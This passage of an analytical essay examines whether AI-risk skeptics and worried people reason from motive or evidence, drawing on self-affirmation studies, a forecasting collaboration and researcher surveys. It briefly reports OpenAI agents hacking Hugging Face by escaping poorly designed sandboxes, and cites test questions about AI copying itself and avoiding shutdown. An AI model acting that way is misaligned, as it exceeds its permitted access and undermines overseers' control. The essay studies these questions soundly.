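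Because students were affirmed at random, both groups should have started with the same beliefs on average, and they read the same material. A student's sense of humour has no bearing on whether executions deter murder. If thinking about it changes her verdict on the evidence, something other than the evidence was influencing her, probably the threat to her self-respect. This design also separates the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs, which most experiments on uneven scrutiny fail to do.

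However, affirmation might do something besides ease a threat, since praise may just put people in a good mood and make them agreeable. Cohen and colleagues answer that a good mood wouldn't explain why students in the third study became more critical of the debater they agreed with. Those students' moods also didn't predict how biased their ratings were, although the study measured mood crudely, with one question. *Affirmed yet unaware* (Sherman et al., 2009) cites other experiments in which affirmation made people process information less thoroughly or negotiate less open-mindedly. Lower resistance also isn't the same as better judgment, since invented statistics persuaded the students who moved furthest in the first two studies.

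### What later experiments found

The effect has been hard to replicate in politics. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, Lyons, Farhart and colleagues combined 11 experiments by eight research teams on subjects such as climate change, immigration and conspiracy theories. One had about 3,800 participants and used a writing task adapted from the original studies. None of the 11 had results that fitted the theory. According to the theory, affirmation should have had the largest effect on people whose identity was under threat. The pooled difference between its effect on their answers and its effect on other people's was −0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of about 0.1 either way.

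This doesn't refute the original studies. Five of the 11 experiments gave participants no new information to judge, and none repeated the death penalty design. Lyons and colleagues also gathered the experiments by asking researchers for unpublished "file drawer" studies, which are more likely to have failed. But many of the earlier successes in politics came from small samples, including three with only 35 to 43 students each.

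The evidence is better for health warnings. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* combined many experiments and found that self-affirmation strengthened people's intentions to change by 0.14 standard deviations and changed their behaviour by 0.32. Both effects are small, and someone can decide to drink less without judging the evidence more fairly.

In one of the studies in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, participants who had affirmed themselves posted fewer negative comments about research that reflected badly on a group they belonged to, so some hostility seems to be defensive. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, affirmed participants argued with somewhat more humility than the control group. They also reported feeling more scared and more sad, so an observer who took visible fear as a sign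 of a closed mind would have judged the wrong group to be closed-minded.

Researchers have also tried increasing the threat by reminding people of death. According to terror management theory, this makes people defend their view of the world more fiercely, which could explain why they resist talk of extinction. But *Not so terrifying after all?* reports a set of failed replications. In one analysis, thinking about death instead of dental pain changed how political views affected judgments, but only among the 51 participants with the lowest self-esteem. An effect confined to one small subgroup may well be due to chance.

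These experiments make it plausible that threat influences some verdicts, but they don't support confident claims about how often it does or whether it has influenced a particular skeptic.

### When a reaction is informative

Anger or ridicule is easier to interpret if we know whether the person is reacting to the conclusion or to the speaker. Suppose Piet, who sells AI tutoring software, sneers at a campaigner's essay about losing control of AI. He may just dislike campaigners. But if a chip supplier whose judgment he trusts later makes the same point politely, and Piet gets just as irritated, although he happily listens to the supplier predict rising sales, then dislike of the speaker can't explain his reaction. The conclusion is probably what bothers him.

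The same test applies to Nadia, who is worried about AI. A fellow campaigner mentions that a new AI system accepted correction in thousands of trials, and Nadia snaps at her. Her colleague is on her side and was neither rude nor triumphant, so Nadia seems to be reacting to the good news itself. She might have a good reason to be angry, such as a concern that companies will use the result to excuse carelessness. If so, she should still be able to say that the result is somewhat reassuring.

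Emotion that depends on who is speaking is much weaker evidence of avoidance than emotion that depends on the conclusion. In his interview with Forlini, LeCun called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and "crazy", but he answered calmly about the danger itself. When asked about OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, he said the agents were doing what people had asked and that the "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, were badly designed. Other people can check that argument regardless of the insults. However, the people he insulted also hold the conclusion he rejects, so the interview doesn't fully show whether he was reacting to them or to the conclusion. His reaction to the same warning from someone he respects would be more informative. The insults that skeptics and worried people traded in autumn 2026 need the same check.

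Bengio is a clearer case among people worried about AI risk. In his October letter, he reproaches Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman for doing too little about the danger, although he says their speeches to the UN Security Council were very similar to his own. They share his conclusion, so he can't be angry with them for reaching an unwelcome one.

A mismatch between what people feel and the probability they state can also suggest that they don't believe the number. Someone who really thought the risk was zero wouldn't usually need to change the subject, as Samir does. Someone who gives catastrophe a 50% chance but never seems troubled by it may be repeating a number she doesn't believe, though she may also have got used to it. But feelings often fail to match sincere estimates, as with people who are afraid during take-off even though they know how safe flying is.

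## Does failing to change one's mind show avoidance?

A skeptic may read the arguments for AI risk, judge them evenly, stay calm, and still not change her mind. People who find the arguments strong tend to see this as another sign of avoidance, because they think a good argument should move an open mind at least a little. How strongly it suggests avoidance depends on how often people change their minds about AI risk when they plainly aren't avoiding the arguments.

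The best evidence comes from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, which grew out of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As Rose Hadshar describes, 80 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range world events) and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity in that tournament. The organisers gave participants an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

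Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments for worrying. Scott Alexander wrote that many participants had barely encountered these arguments before, and that discussing them for a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions probably wasn't enough. The institute designed its second project partly to find out if he was right.

### Eighty hours of argument

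For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

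Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or almost no economy for at least a million years. This definition excludes futures in which people survive under the control of machines, though many people worried about AI would also call those catastrophes.

The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. As extra work, the skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and most attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. The skeptics worked a median of 80 hours, and the concerned participants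 worked a median of 31.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one more raised hers only to correct a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the skeptics' arguments explain little of that. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. One had learned more about how often other species died out once humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, so may have been as worried as before. The sixth gave no reason.

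These skeptics behaved very differently from people avoiding an argument. They agreed to take part, read the other side's essays, and worked more than twice as long as the people they disagreed with, yet all 11 were still skeptics at the end.

That limits the likelihood ratio for this sign. If every reasoned dismisser keeps her view after hearing the arguments, avoiders can't keep theirs more often, so the ratio can't be above 1. But 11 people is a small sample. If only 76% of reasoned dismissers kept their view, all 11 would still do so about one time in twenty. Even then, the ratio could be at most 1/0.76, or about 1.3, which would raise an observer's estimate that a skeptic is avoiding the argument from 50% to 57%.

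This calculation assumes that all 11 were reasoned dismissers, but someone can work hard on a question and still have a motive for not changing their mind, such as pride in a forecasting record. The institute also picked these skeptics for being collaborative and giving good reasons, so other skeptics may behave differently.

### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that too many things would have to go wrong. The skeptics knew that the concerned participants thought nobody could yet make advanced AI pursue human values, and that competition would make companies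 careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the first explanation. They accept that someone may summarise an argument well without really understanding it, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group. Still, a person who had avoided thinking about the argument would struggle to summarise it well.

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should have agreed much more once they imagined knowing how those years had turned out, but they mostly didn't.

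The third explanation, which was about the longer term, had more support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned). When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including the loss of half the population and a steep fall in human well-being, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics didn't expect this until 2450.

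People who can't bear to think about an AI disaster don't usually give it a 30% chance, so these answers make it hard to believe that the skeptics were avoiding the idea. One of them said that skeptics would consider even a 1% risk high. Fear of extinction could explain why they placed the disaster beyond their own lifetimes, but it can't explain why some of them also expected household robots and virtual reality to spread slowly.

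Neither timing nor the difficulty of killing everyone fully explained the disagreement. When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

The fourth explanation was that the groups' worldviews differed beyond AI. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that machines would soon wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would carry on safely beside something more intelligent. The skeptics also thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas the concerned participants thought many things would have to go right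 for it to survive.

Two people can be equally unsure about every step and still reach opposite conclusions about the risk, if they disagree about how the steps combine. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of going wrong. Someone who thinks catastrophe requires all five to go wrong will put its probability at about 3%, while someone who thinks survival requires all five to go right will put the probability of catastrophe at about 97%.

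Rosenberg and colleagues don't know where such differences come from. They suggest a combination of knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives. They also write that the lack of convergence raises the question of how much people's beliefs depend on explicit arguments, how much on worldviews that are hard to put into words, and how much on "non-epistemic factors", and they cite Kunda's review of motivated reasoning. They leave this question open, and it applies to both groups. The project didn't test whether anyone had adopted a worldview because it was comforting.

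### How far a good reason should move someone

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and what probability they would give to catastrophe if it was yes. The researchers then calculated the probability each participant should give to catastrophe if the answer was no.

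To show how informative a typical participant's best question was, Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrative examples.

| | A skeptic | A concerned person |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 1% | 25% |
| If the event happens (20% chance) | 3.37% | 6.2% |
| If it doesn't happen (80% chance) | 0.41% | 29.7% |

Both examples obey the conservation of expected evidence, since the possible future estimates average out to the present one:

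0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

By the researchers' measure, the skeptic learns more from her question than the concerned person does from hers, relative to how much each has left to learn. The skeptic gets about 10% of the information she would get from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen, while the concerned person gets about 5%. Yet the skeptic's estimate moves by an average of only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the concerned person. An observer who judged them by percentage points would think the skeptic eight times as stubborn. Even if she does nothing wrong, the skeptic would also become more skeptical four times out of five.

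The change in her estimate looks larger as a ratio, since the estimate either more than triples or falls by more than half. But as with Ruth, the verdict "very unlikely" would hide the change.

The same rule limits how strongly someone with a low estimate can expect to become worried. If her estimate is p, the chance that it will ever rise to a higher level q can be no greater than p/q. Otherwise the average of her possible future estimates would be above p, and she should already have raised her estimate. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to ever reaching 20%. Someone at 25%, by contrast, can consistently give up to a 75% chance to one day thinking the risk is close to zero.

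So when skeptics with very low estimates barely change them, they are doing what good reasoners with those estimates would usually do. But a person who reached 0.1% through wishful thinking would change their estimate just as little.

The actual cruxes suggest what kind of evidence each group wanted.

| Question (to be settled by about 2030) | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics' risk estimate if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no |
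|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off? | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Will three of five named AI safety researchers say they have halved their estimates? | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Will AI be responsible for solving one of a set of famous mathematical problems? | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |

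These are all medians, often from different people, so a row needn't average out to one person's estimate.

The first question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find such abilities by 2030. It did the most to bring the groups together, but the answer would narrow the 23-point gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about one percentage point. Most of that would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if the tests found nothing. If the tests did find these abilities, the median skeptic would raise her estimate tenfold, but only to 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 25% might still accuse her of ignoring the evidence, even though she had changed her estimate exactly as she said she would.

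Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic wouldn't change their own estimate at all if the safety researchers halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen new evidence that would convince you too. Group loyalty could also explain the pattern, but they think it is less likely.

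### Forecasts that have come due

The question about famous mathematical problems has in effect been answered. Its list included the Riemann hypothesis, which has since been proved with Claude's help, although a panel of experts must still agree that the key pieces of the proof came from an AI system. In 2023 the skeptics considered this kind of success more likely than the concerned participants did, and the median skeptic said it would make almost no difference to her estimate of the risk.

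If one of these skeptics was unmoved by the proof, she was reacting as she had said she would three and a half years earlier. She committed herself before she knew the outcome, so nobody can accuse her of inventing an excuse. Few public skeptics have made such a commitment.

Other forecasts underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports a September 2025 follow-up showing that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the results AI systems later achieved on several benchmarks.

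It isn't obvious how much this should change a skeptic's estimate of the risk. Most questions about AI's abilities were weak cruxes for both groups, so the skeptics had already indicated that faster progress alone wouldn't worry them much. However, a skeptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James said his view would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd century or later. He thought it would take a long time to build such an AI, longer for it to go wrong, and longer still for it to kill everyone. If James now expects such an AI to be built decades sooner, more of the danger falls before 2100 and his estimate should rise. It would be suspicious if he kept the same estimate, because the slow schedule was his stated reason for it.

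People are also poor at predicting what will change their minds. The concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but within weeks three of them had lowered their estimates because officials and the public were paying more attention to the risk. One of the three had gone from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. The researchers also asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second much larger than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate after such disasters was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer, but 17% when they had an hour, which was lower than their estimate without any disasters. An observer who sees a skeptic fail to update as she promised should therefore allow that she may have predicted her own reaction badly.

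It can also be unclear whether the event she had in mind has happened. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may take "an AI resists being switched off" to mean a system defying a government, while a skeptic may imagine a harmless program that technically meets the description. One of the project's questions was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it showed power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking on its own initiative. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face may not count, because if LeCun is right that the agents were following instructions, they weren't acting on their own initiative. A skeptic could then ignore the attack without going back on her word.

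### Where people do change their minds

A meeting at Harvard in March 2026 had more effect in about an hour than the collaboration had in eight weeks. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 people answered both surveys, and their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the increase came from people who had heard less about the subject beforehand.

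| How much they had heard or read before | Number of people | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The experts probably kept their estimates because they had taken Soares's points into account years earlier, so hearing them again gave them no reason to change. Greater initial worry doesn't explain it, since the experts and the newcomers had started with similar estimates. The same could be true of the institute's skeptics, who had already spent months on these questions in the tournament. Before an observer reads anything into a skeptic's failure to update, she should find out whether the skeptic was hearing the argument for the first time.

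The Harvard figures have several weaknesses. Soares and Kestin studied their own event, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him. Respondents chose from ranges up to 20 points wide, so someone who moved from 42% to 58% would count as unchanged. Only ten respondents described themselves as experts. Most of the audience was worried before arriving, so the results are weak evidence of how skeptics would have responded.

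Adversarial collaborations offer evidence on whether people change their minds in response to new data, rather than arguments alone. In these projects, researchers with opposing theories design a study together, often with a neutral arbiter, and agree in advance on what would count as a fair test. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the experiences of 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory held under different conditions.

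Only a third of the scholars reported a change after running a joint experiment, so it's no surprise that forecasters who mostly exchanged arguments didn't converge. But none of the 29 scholars in the survey said that the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. Isch and colleagues consider motivated reasoning a possible cause. They also point out that 87 people received the invitation, so scholars whose theories did badly may not have replied. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't called for it, because both sides had usually been partly right. The pattern therefore gives some reason to suspect bias in the group, but it can't show which scholars were biased.

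Psychologists have often argued that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet psychological needs, and that contrary evidence has little effect because believers want the theories to be true. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject. Each participant described the belief, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then had a short conversation with the AI model GPT-4o, which presented evidence against that belief.

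Confidence fell by an average of 10 points for conspiracy beliefs and 5 points for the others. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, and this made no significant difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the evidence itself changed people's minds. Many of these believers had probably ignored plenty of contrary evidence before, and an observer could easily have decided that they didn't want to know. But at least some of them seem never to have heard a good answer to their own reasons.

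The believers may still have had motives, since Kunda showed that motivated people respond to evidence too. After a fall of 10 points from about 85, the average participant was still fairly convinced. Everyone in the experiment talked to a debunker, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the fall came from a wish to be agreeable. But the result does undermine the inference that people who haven't been persuaded by the evidence don't want to be.

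Tailored answers may work less well on AI risk. A conspiracy theory about a past event usually makes claims that people can check, such as the temperature at which steel weakens, whereas the AI risk debate is about machines that don't exist yet. The institute's skeptics had eight weeks of answers from people who knew their objections well, and they still didn't change their minds. Many of them distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see AI systems behave dangerously in the real world, which the concerned participants could hardly show them in the spring of 2023. A skeptic who makes the same demand today has more to examine, including the attack on Hugging Face. If she has looked into the attack, she should be able to explain why it falls short of what she asked for.

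## Do the same signs apply to people who are worried about AI?

People who worry about AI usually look for these signs in skeptics, but worried people have motives too. If a sign can distinguish motivated avoidance from reasoned dismissal, a similar one should distinguish people who have talked themselves into worrying from people who have good reasons to worry.

### What each side suspects of the other

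The motive that worried people most often attribute to skeptics is comfort. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, both take the risk seriously. In a published conversation, they say that many people believe what they want to believe about it. Ivanov's mother told him that she wanted him to be wrong. Meindertsma says that many people openly tell him they would rather not look into the subject because it is too unpleasant. Such an admission is much better evidence of avoidance than any of the five signs, but only for the people who make it.

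Other suspected motives are income, professional identity and dislike of the people giving the warning. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, of a research group at Boston University, attribute all three to writers, artists and academics who attack AI. They add that opposing AI has become a way to show loyalty to one's social circle. Their essay is about criticism of AI in general, such as the complaint that chatbots are unreliable, and these motives don't necessarily make people skeptical about catastrophe. A translator who is losing work to AI might insist that it understands nothing, which makes the idea of an AI takeover sound absurd. But she might also welcome the claim that AI could kill everyone, because that would be a reason to ban it. An observer who knows her motive still can't tell which view it would lead her to.

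People who worry about AI are suspected of being motivated by money, status and loyalty. AI Impacts, a research project that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about the risk, responds in its *FAQ* to the charge that it designs its surveys to please funders. Its leader, Katja Grace, says that money for such work is easy to find. She also thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on paying people to respond, which reduces bias, and then introduce bias to please a funder. Loyalty and reputation are harder to rule out as motives. Nadia, who sees three routes to catastrophe, has spent years warning her friends about them. If she changed her mind, she would lose face and perhaps some of those friends.

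A sense of purpose can also be a motive. Ivanov says that he works on AI safety partly because it's a lot of fun, and that he wouldn't exchange it for any other job. Meindertsma enjoys campaigning much less than his ordinary database work, but does it because he feels responsible.

### Looking for the five signs among the worried

Most people who are worried about AI became worried by reading or hearing the arguments, so few of them have refused to engage with those arguments. They are more likely to neglect the counterarguments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, for example, it was the skeptics who did extra reading from the other side. Field found that AI safety researchers were slightly less familiar than other experts with technical ideas in machine learning, but the survey included only about ten safety researchers, and not knowing a statistical method is different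 from ignoring an objection.

Ivanov's account may contain a case of uneven scrutiny. When he first became frightened, he asked technically trained acquaintances about the risk and found all their reassurances weak. They may well have been weak, and Ivanov accepts that there are better arguments against the risk, which he says come from within the AI safety community. But he was already having panic attacks when he judged his acquaintances' answers, and we can't tell whether he would have been as strict with an alarming answer of the same quality.

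The community's changing arguments are a documented example of shifting reasons, although many of them changed because the technology did. Strong emotion is documented too. Meindertsma cried every few days for about two months after he saw GPT-4 and began to picture how things could go wrong in his own life. He had already been thinking about AI safety for years without feeling scared, so fear probably didn't produce his belief. Ivanov's case is less clear, because his worry and panic attacks began at about the same time, after he read a conversation with Google's LaMDA model. He also describes himself as an anxious person.

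Meindertsma says he sometimes has to "stick my head in the sand" to function. This is a kind of avoidance, but he avoids the distress without giving up his belief in the risk. Samir gives up that belief, telling people the risk is zero because he can't bear to think about the remaining 4%.

Worried people do sometimes update and become less worried, as Garfinkel and about half of the concerned participants in the institute's project did. Others have given much the same warning for over a decade, which could mean that they ignored reassuring evidence or that they didn't find any.

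### How a fair question can catch mostly one side

Imagine 200 skeptics and 200 concerned people, with 100 motivated reasoners in each group. An observer asks all of them whether they have ever refused to read an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. She then tries a second question, which is whether they have ever refused to read a case against their own view. (All the figures are invented.)

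| Number who say yes | Motivated skeptics | Other skeptics | Motivated concerned | Other concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to read a case for AI risk | 60 | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| Refused to read a case against their own view | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

A yes to the first question has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in both groups, so the question is fair in that sense. But it casts suspicion on 100 skeptics and only 10 concerned people, even though both groups contain the same number of motivated reasoners. If the observer concludes that skeptics are ten times as likely to be avoiding something, that tenfold difference comes from her choice of question.

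The second question is better, but it still depends on what people have had the chance to refuse. A skeptic who works in technology may have five colleagues urging him to read about AI risk. If Nadia's friends all share her view, nobody sends her the best case against it, and she can truthfully say she has never turned it down. It would be more informative to ask both of them to name the strongest argument on the other side and explain why it fails.

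### Are the companies' warnings good for business?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who also worked there, put the chance of this within ten years above 10%. Within days, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined calls to slow AI development. Many commentators suspected a commercial motive.

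Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of extinction conveniently draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported in early 2024 that critics were already saying the same about effective altruism. Lennard added that the talk is convenient whatever the executives believe, which makes the charge less useful as evidence about motives. Executives can benefit from warning about extinction without that benefit being the reason they believe the warning.

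In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball accuses the technology industry of something closer to motivated reasoning. Ball says the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations no one else can understand, and now seems to believe it. On this account, the executives sincerely find the danger plausible, partly because it flatters them.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, 2026) lists two further versions. In one, the warnings are hype, meant to suggest that an AI that could kill everyone must also be clever enough to run an office. In the other, which Alexander considers the most popular, the companies want rules that only large firms with political connections can satisfy.

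Coxon had anticipated the hype theory in posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and said that executives tone it down in public. If the fear were a sales pitch, we would expect them to exaggerate it. This is one man's testimony about private conversations, though Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

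### Three tests of a motive

Alexander's reply amounts to three tests that apply to any alleged motive. Do people without the motive also hold the belief? Did the accused person hold it before they had the motive? Would the belief serve the motive?

On the first, Alexander points to worried people who don't work for AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the risk, which he put at between 10% and 50%. Alexander says that Hinton wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, but this was true only after he resigned. Bengio worked at a university. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that by September 2026 Christiano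 saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

These examples make a purely commercial explanation implausible for the people named, but someone could pick equally impressive skeptics. Alexander therefore also cites a 2024 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and Alexander says most were academics without company ties. He reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority.

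The first figure, "over half", is at or just above the top of the range from the 2023 round of the same survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The median answer was 5% to most of the questions and 10% to one. Most respondents (68%) also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. A median of 5% is still enough for Alexander's purpose, since it means that many researchers with no company to promote consider a catastrophe a real possibility.

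A newer survey supports the same conclusion, though it asked about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

### Who answers a survey about AI risk?

Worried researchers might be more willing to answer such surveys, and this kind of self-selection can be very strong. People who chose to attend the event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it started, compared with 16.2% for AI researchers in the 2023 survey.

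AI Impacts tried to limit the problem by writing to about 20,000 authors individually with an invitation that didn't mention risk. Only 15% took part, but about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. About 10% said the social effects of machines smarter than humans were a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about these effects only a little or very little, the median risk estimate was still 5%.

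That last result is also relevant to the motives that skeptics attribute to the worried. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about the subject has no reputation staked on it, no friends in the movement and no funding for working on it. But she also has no considered opinion, and when asked for a probability she may choose 5% because it sounds like a suitably small number. The result also doesn't explain why committed people give much higher estimates, such as the 25% median in the institute's concerned group. They may know more, they may have joined the movement because they were already worried, or loyalty may have raised their estimates.

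O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They think it treats researchers as prophets and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Their survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, asked 4,260 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. In answer to another question, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

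The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day. Self-selection is also a bigger problem in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, whose final sample was about 4% of the people invited. Still, their results are a useful check on Alexander's claim that outside experts are "just as concerned" as those at the companies. Few of their respondents treated extinction as their main worry, whereas Coxon resigned over it.

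Movement between groups can also distort the first test. Suppose 100 people join an AI company and 50 of them already think the risk is serious, the same share as outside. Working there gives them a motive that persuades 10 more. Then 20 of the 60 worried employees resign in protest, which leaves 40 worried people out of 80. An observer will find that half the people inside are worried and half the people outside, and she will conclude that the motive had no effect, although it changed ten minds. (The figures are invented, but the resignations of Coxon and Kokotajlo are real.)

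### What came first, and who gains

Anthropic's Dario Amodei took part in a long written discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013. Alexander points out that Amodei wasn't working in technology then, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate on safety. Anthropic's profits therefore can't be what first convinced him of the danger or the need for coordination.

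Motives that Amodei acquired later could have stopped him from changing his mind. Someone who buys a house because she thinks the neighbourhood is safe formed that belief before she had any money at stake. But once she owns the house, she has a reason to discount reports of burglaries. So even when the second test shows that a motive didn't create a belief, the motive may still be keeping the belief in place. Amodei may also have had different motives in 2013, when he was debating strategy with Yudkowsky and other people who cared about the same problem.

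This test can also conflict with the sign of failing to update. Saying the same thing for thirteen years helps to clear Amodei of the commercial motive, but it could also suggest that he isn't responding to evidence. To check whether he is, an observer would need to know how his probability estimate changed as the technology developed, because it could have moved a good deal while his general position stayed the same.

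Alexander's third argument is that if the warnings were a corporate plot, it would be an "incredibly dumb" one. This is easy to believe if the plot was meant to create hype. A company that says its product might kill everyone gives lawmakers a reason to restrict it, and Lennard notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. The theory about regulation needs more care, because a costly rule can help a large company. If a safety rule costs every developer $100 million a year, a firm that earns $5 billion can easily absorb it, while a rival that earns $80 million may close and leave its customers to the larger firm. But a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced development would restrict the leading companies first and give smaller ones time to catch up.

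Ball's version is the hardest to dismiss with these tests, because a belief can flatter people even when it loses them money. Academics who build AI systems might also be flattered by the belief that their field is producing something enormously powerful, so their agreement doesn't show that flattery plays no part. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had no such stake in AI, and they thought extinction much less likely than the AI experts did. We would expect that difference if Ball were right, but also if the experts understood AI better.

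### The same tests on a skeptic

Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If readers are meant to infer that money explains LeCun's lack of worry, they should apply the same tests to that inference as to the charge against Amodei.

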